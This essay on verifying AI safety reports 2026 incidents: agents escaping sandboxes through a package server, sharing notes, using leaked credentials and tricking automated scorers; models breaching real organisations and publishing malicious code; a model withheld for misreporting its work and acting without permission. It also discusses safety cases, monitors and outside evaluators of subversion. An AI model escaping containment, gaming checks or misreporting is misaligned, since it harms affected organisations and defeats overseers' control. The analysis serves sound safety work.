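OpenAI practically had a list of known failures before the attack. By the end of May, agents had already used the package server to get online, exchanged notes, and found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed by accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. A list helps only if somebody with the authority to stop a test reads it, and even then it may not prevent an attack. The repairs in early July dealt with the failures on the list, but the agents found a route that wasn't on it.

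A proof could easily have missed the problem too. If OpenAI had proved that no sandbox had a direct connection to the internet, the proof would have remained correct throughout the attack. OpenAI needed to rule out indirect paths as well, and a proof of that would have had to cover the package server's code, including its unknown flaws. Removing the server and proving something about the remaining system is much easier. OpenAI did remove it from that environment, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access at all.

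Such a proof would also need to be repeated, because engineers keep changing the network. In September, after OpenAI tightened its controls, another agent found a gap in them and queried a public chatbot.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Since the tests were misconfigured, the first fault was in the environment. Whether the models' behaviour was also at fault depends on whether they could tell that their targets were real, because if they couldn't, they were doing what they had been told to do in the test.

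These failures should have been easier to prevent. Any checklist should include confirming that the test can't reach real systems, and a program can check a network's settings against a written rule. If the mistake was in those settings, such a check would have caught it without anyone discovering a new flaw.

### Holding a model back and letting one go

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have followed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

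OpenAI could decide against releasing the model based on the failures found in testing, without knowing how often the model would deceive real customers. If the tests exaggerated the problem, OpenAI lost a release, but no customer was harmed.

The decision still needed a standard, because a company that refused to release models with known failures would never release any model. Jain spoke of higher levels of deception than in GPT-6 Astra, so that model presumably deceives people sometimes too. The standard seems to have been roughly "no worse than the last model". That is a reasonable minimum, but it may not be strict enough for long, because a more capable model can do more damage even if it oversteps its instructions only as often as its predecessor.

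To release a model, a developer has to claim that it will be safe even in uses that nobody has tried. The developer usually publishes its evidence in a system card, a report on the model's test results and safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, has resigned and argues that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release.

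According to the same article, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in a hundred runs is 78%, so the figure can't support the claim that the model stays where people put it. Anthropic released the model anyway. I think that decision can be defended only with evidence about what happens after an attempt, such as whether the sandbox holds and whether a monitor raises the alarm in time. A 1.5% rate may be tolerable if that evidence is good, but would otherwise be a reason to hold the model back.

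OpenAI offers evidence of this sort for its own products. Its customers use models with standing instructions and checks that the July tests left out. OpenAI later repeated the test with its products' instructions and software, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. In a separate check, a reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in July. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls them preliminary, and they concern a failure that its engineers already knew about. The remaining risk also depends on how often agents misbehaved before, since a 100-fold reduction from 10% of runs would still leave one run in a thousand.

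A good refusal rate doesn't show that a model is safe either. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. Wang and colleagues' earlier certificates for whole conversations had supported the same conclusion.

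Developers often fill these gaps by releasing a model to a few people and watching how it behaves. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored access to a limited group, and it took this as support for gradual release. Robinson concludes the opposite, that a company which learns from failures after they happen guarantees that some will happen. Both can be right about different harms, because a company can apologise for a leaked address and fix the cause, but can't learn much from a failure that destroys it.

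OpenAI has also begun to ask for positive evidence before training. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). The run restarted on 28 August.

### Putting the evidence together

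No single test or proof establishes that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in other dangerous industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. A good safety case also lists the doubts that would defeat each claim if they were justified.

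The company with the email assistant might make this its main claim: "For the next three months, this version of the assistant will reveal private addresses to ordinary customers in at most one reply in 1,000, and outsiders won't be able to extract the whole list."

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software never sends a listed address to somebody who isn't entitled to it | A proof about the program that sends the mail | A new employee's address isn't on the list; the assistant gets a second way to send text, such as calendar invitations |
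| Replies to ordinary customers reveal addresses in other forms at most once in 1,000 | People read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and found no leak | The company updates the model; customers start writing different emails |
| An outsider can't get the assistant to send the whole list | A proof that every message passes a check on where its contents came from; a red team that failed | Somebody marks the list as public |
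| If addresses do leak, staff stop the assistant within an hour | A drill with a planted leak | The person on call sees the alert and decides that it can wait |

The last doubt is about what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. The table also shows why the company needs several kinds of evidence. The sample covers addresses spelled out in words, which the first proof misses, but it does not cover attacks by outsiders.

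*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for advanced AI, recommends drawing a safety case's claims as a flow chart, with an optional probability for each. If a case depends on four claims and a company is 95% sure of each, it can be at least 80% sure of the whole case, because the four 5% chances of error add up to 20%.

Backups reduce the risk only if they fail independently. Suppose a filter misses one leak in 100 and a monitor also misses one in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a leak one time in 10,000. If both rely on the same out-of-date list, they may both miss it one time in 100. OpenAI drew this lesson from July, when one package server gave the agents a shared password, a message board and a way out. It now wants overlapping controls that don't depend on each other.

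The framework also requires developers to argue that each part of a system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, and then to consider how the parts could cause one together. In July the agents shared their discoveries, so an argument about one agent in one sandbox would have been badly incomplete.

### What OpenAI would require before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details:

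- People and AI agents review the training tasks, and the scoring programs penalise models that exploit the test environment.
- Developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop.
- Partly trained models attack the sandboxes and every service that a model could reach, so that engineers can close the gaps.
- Monitors watch the agents live, and the records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.

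Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for training frontier AI, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

The third item addresses the false assumption behind the July attack. The automatic pause might not have helped, since responders did look at the 27 June alert and let the test continue. A separate rule that OpenAI introduced in August probably would have helped. Under that rule, safety teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

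The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, a large gap that OpenAI acknowledges. Mowshowitz welcomed them in thezvi but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of precautions. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it.

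### Arguing against the safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the product is safe. A team that has to show this will look for supporting evidence and may not look hard for evidence against it. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

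This is a serious problem for AI developers, who lose money for every week they delay a release. The usual remedy is to have an independent person try to refute the argument. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, but the dissenters still work for the company. Outsiders have had limited access so far. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that for the July incident, two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for independent investigations of the causes of the most serious incidents, or at least independent review.

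On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the plan for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its assessment has the outline of a safety case. The question is whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion, and there are four claims to test:

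1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The July incident bears on two of these claims. The models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated scorers, which supports the fourth claim, at least for those models. The first claim looks weaker, because training had rewarded agents for breaking the rules of their tasks. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, so how much the incident weakens the first claim depends largely on whether tricking a scoring program counts as subversion.

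Apollo will publish its conclusions along with the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The more worrying restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz also notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Even so, four months should give Apollo a much better chance of finding a false assumption than six days.

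### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red teaming), and to document the results. In verification terms, developers must try to falsify the claim that a model is safe and reduce the risks they find. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could provide some of the independent challenge that safety cases need. Neither requires developers to prove that a model is safe, which is sensible because nobody can currently do so.

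The law also lets developers decide much of how they assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's act and a Californian law on frontier AI, applies its risk assessment to released models. The assessment includes internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around human oversight. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
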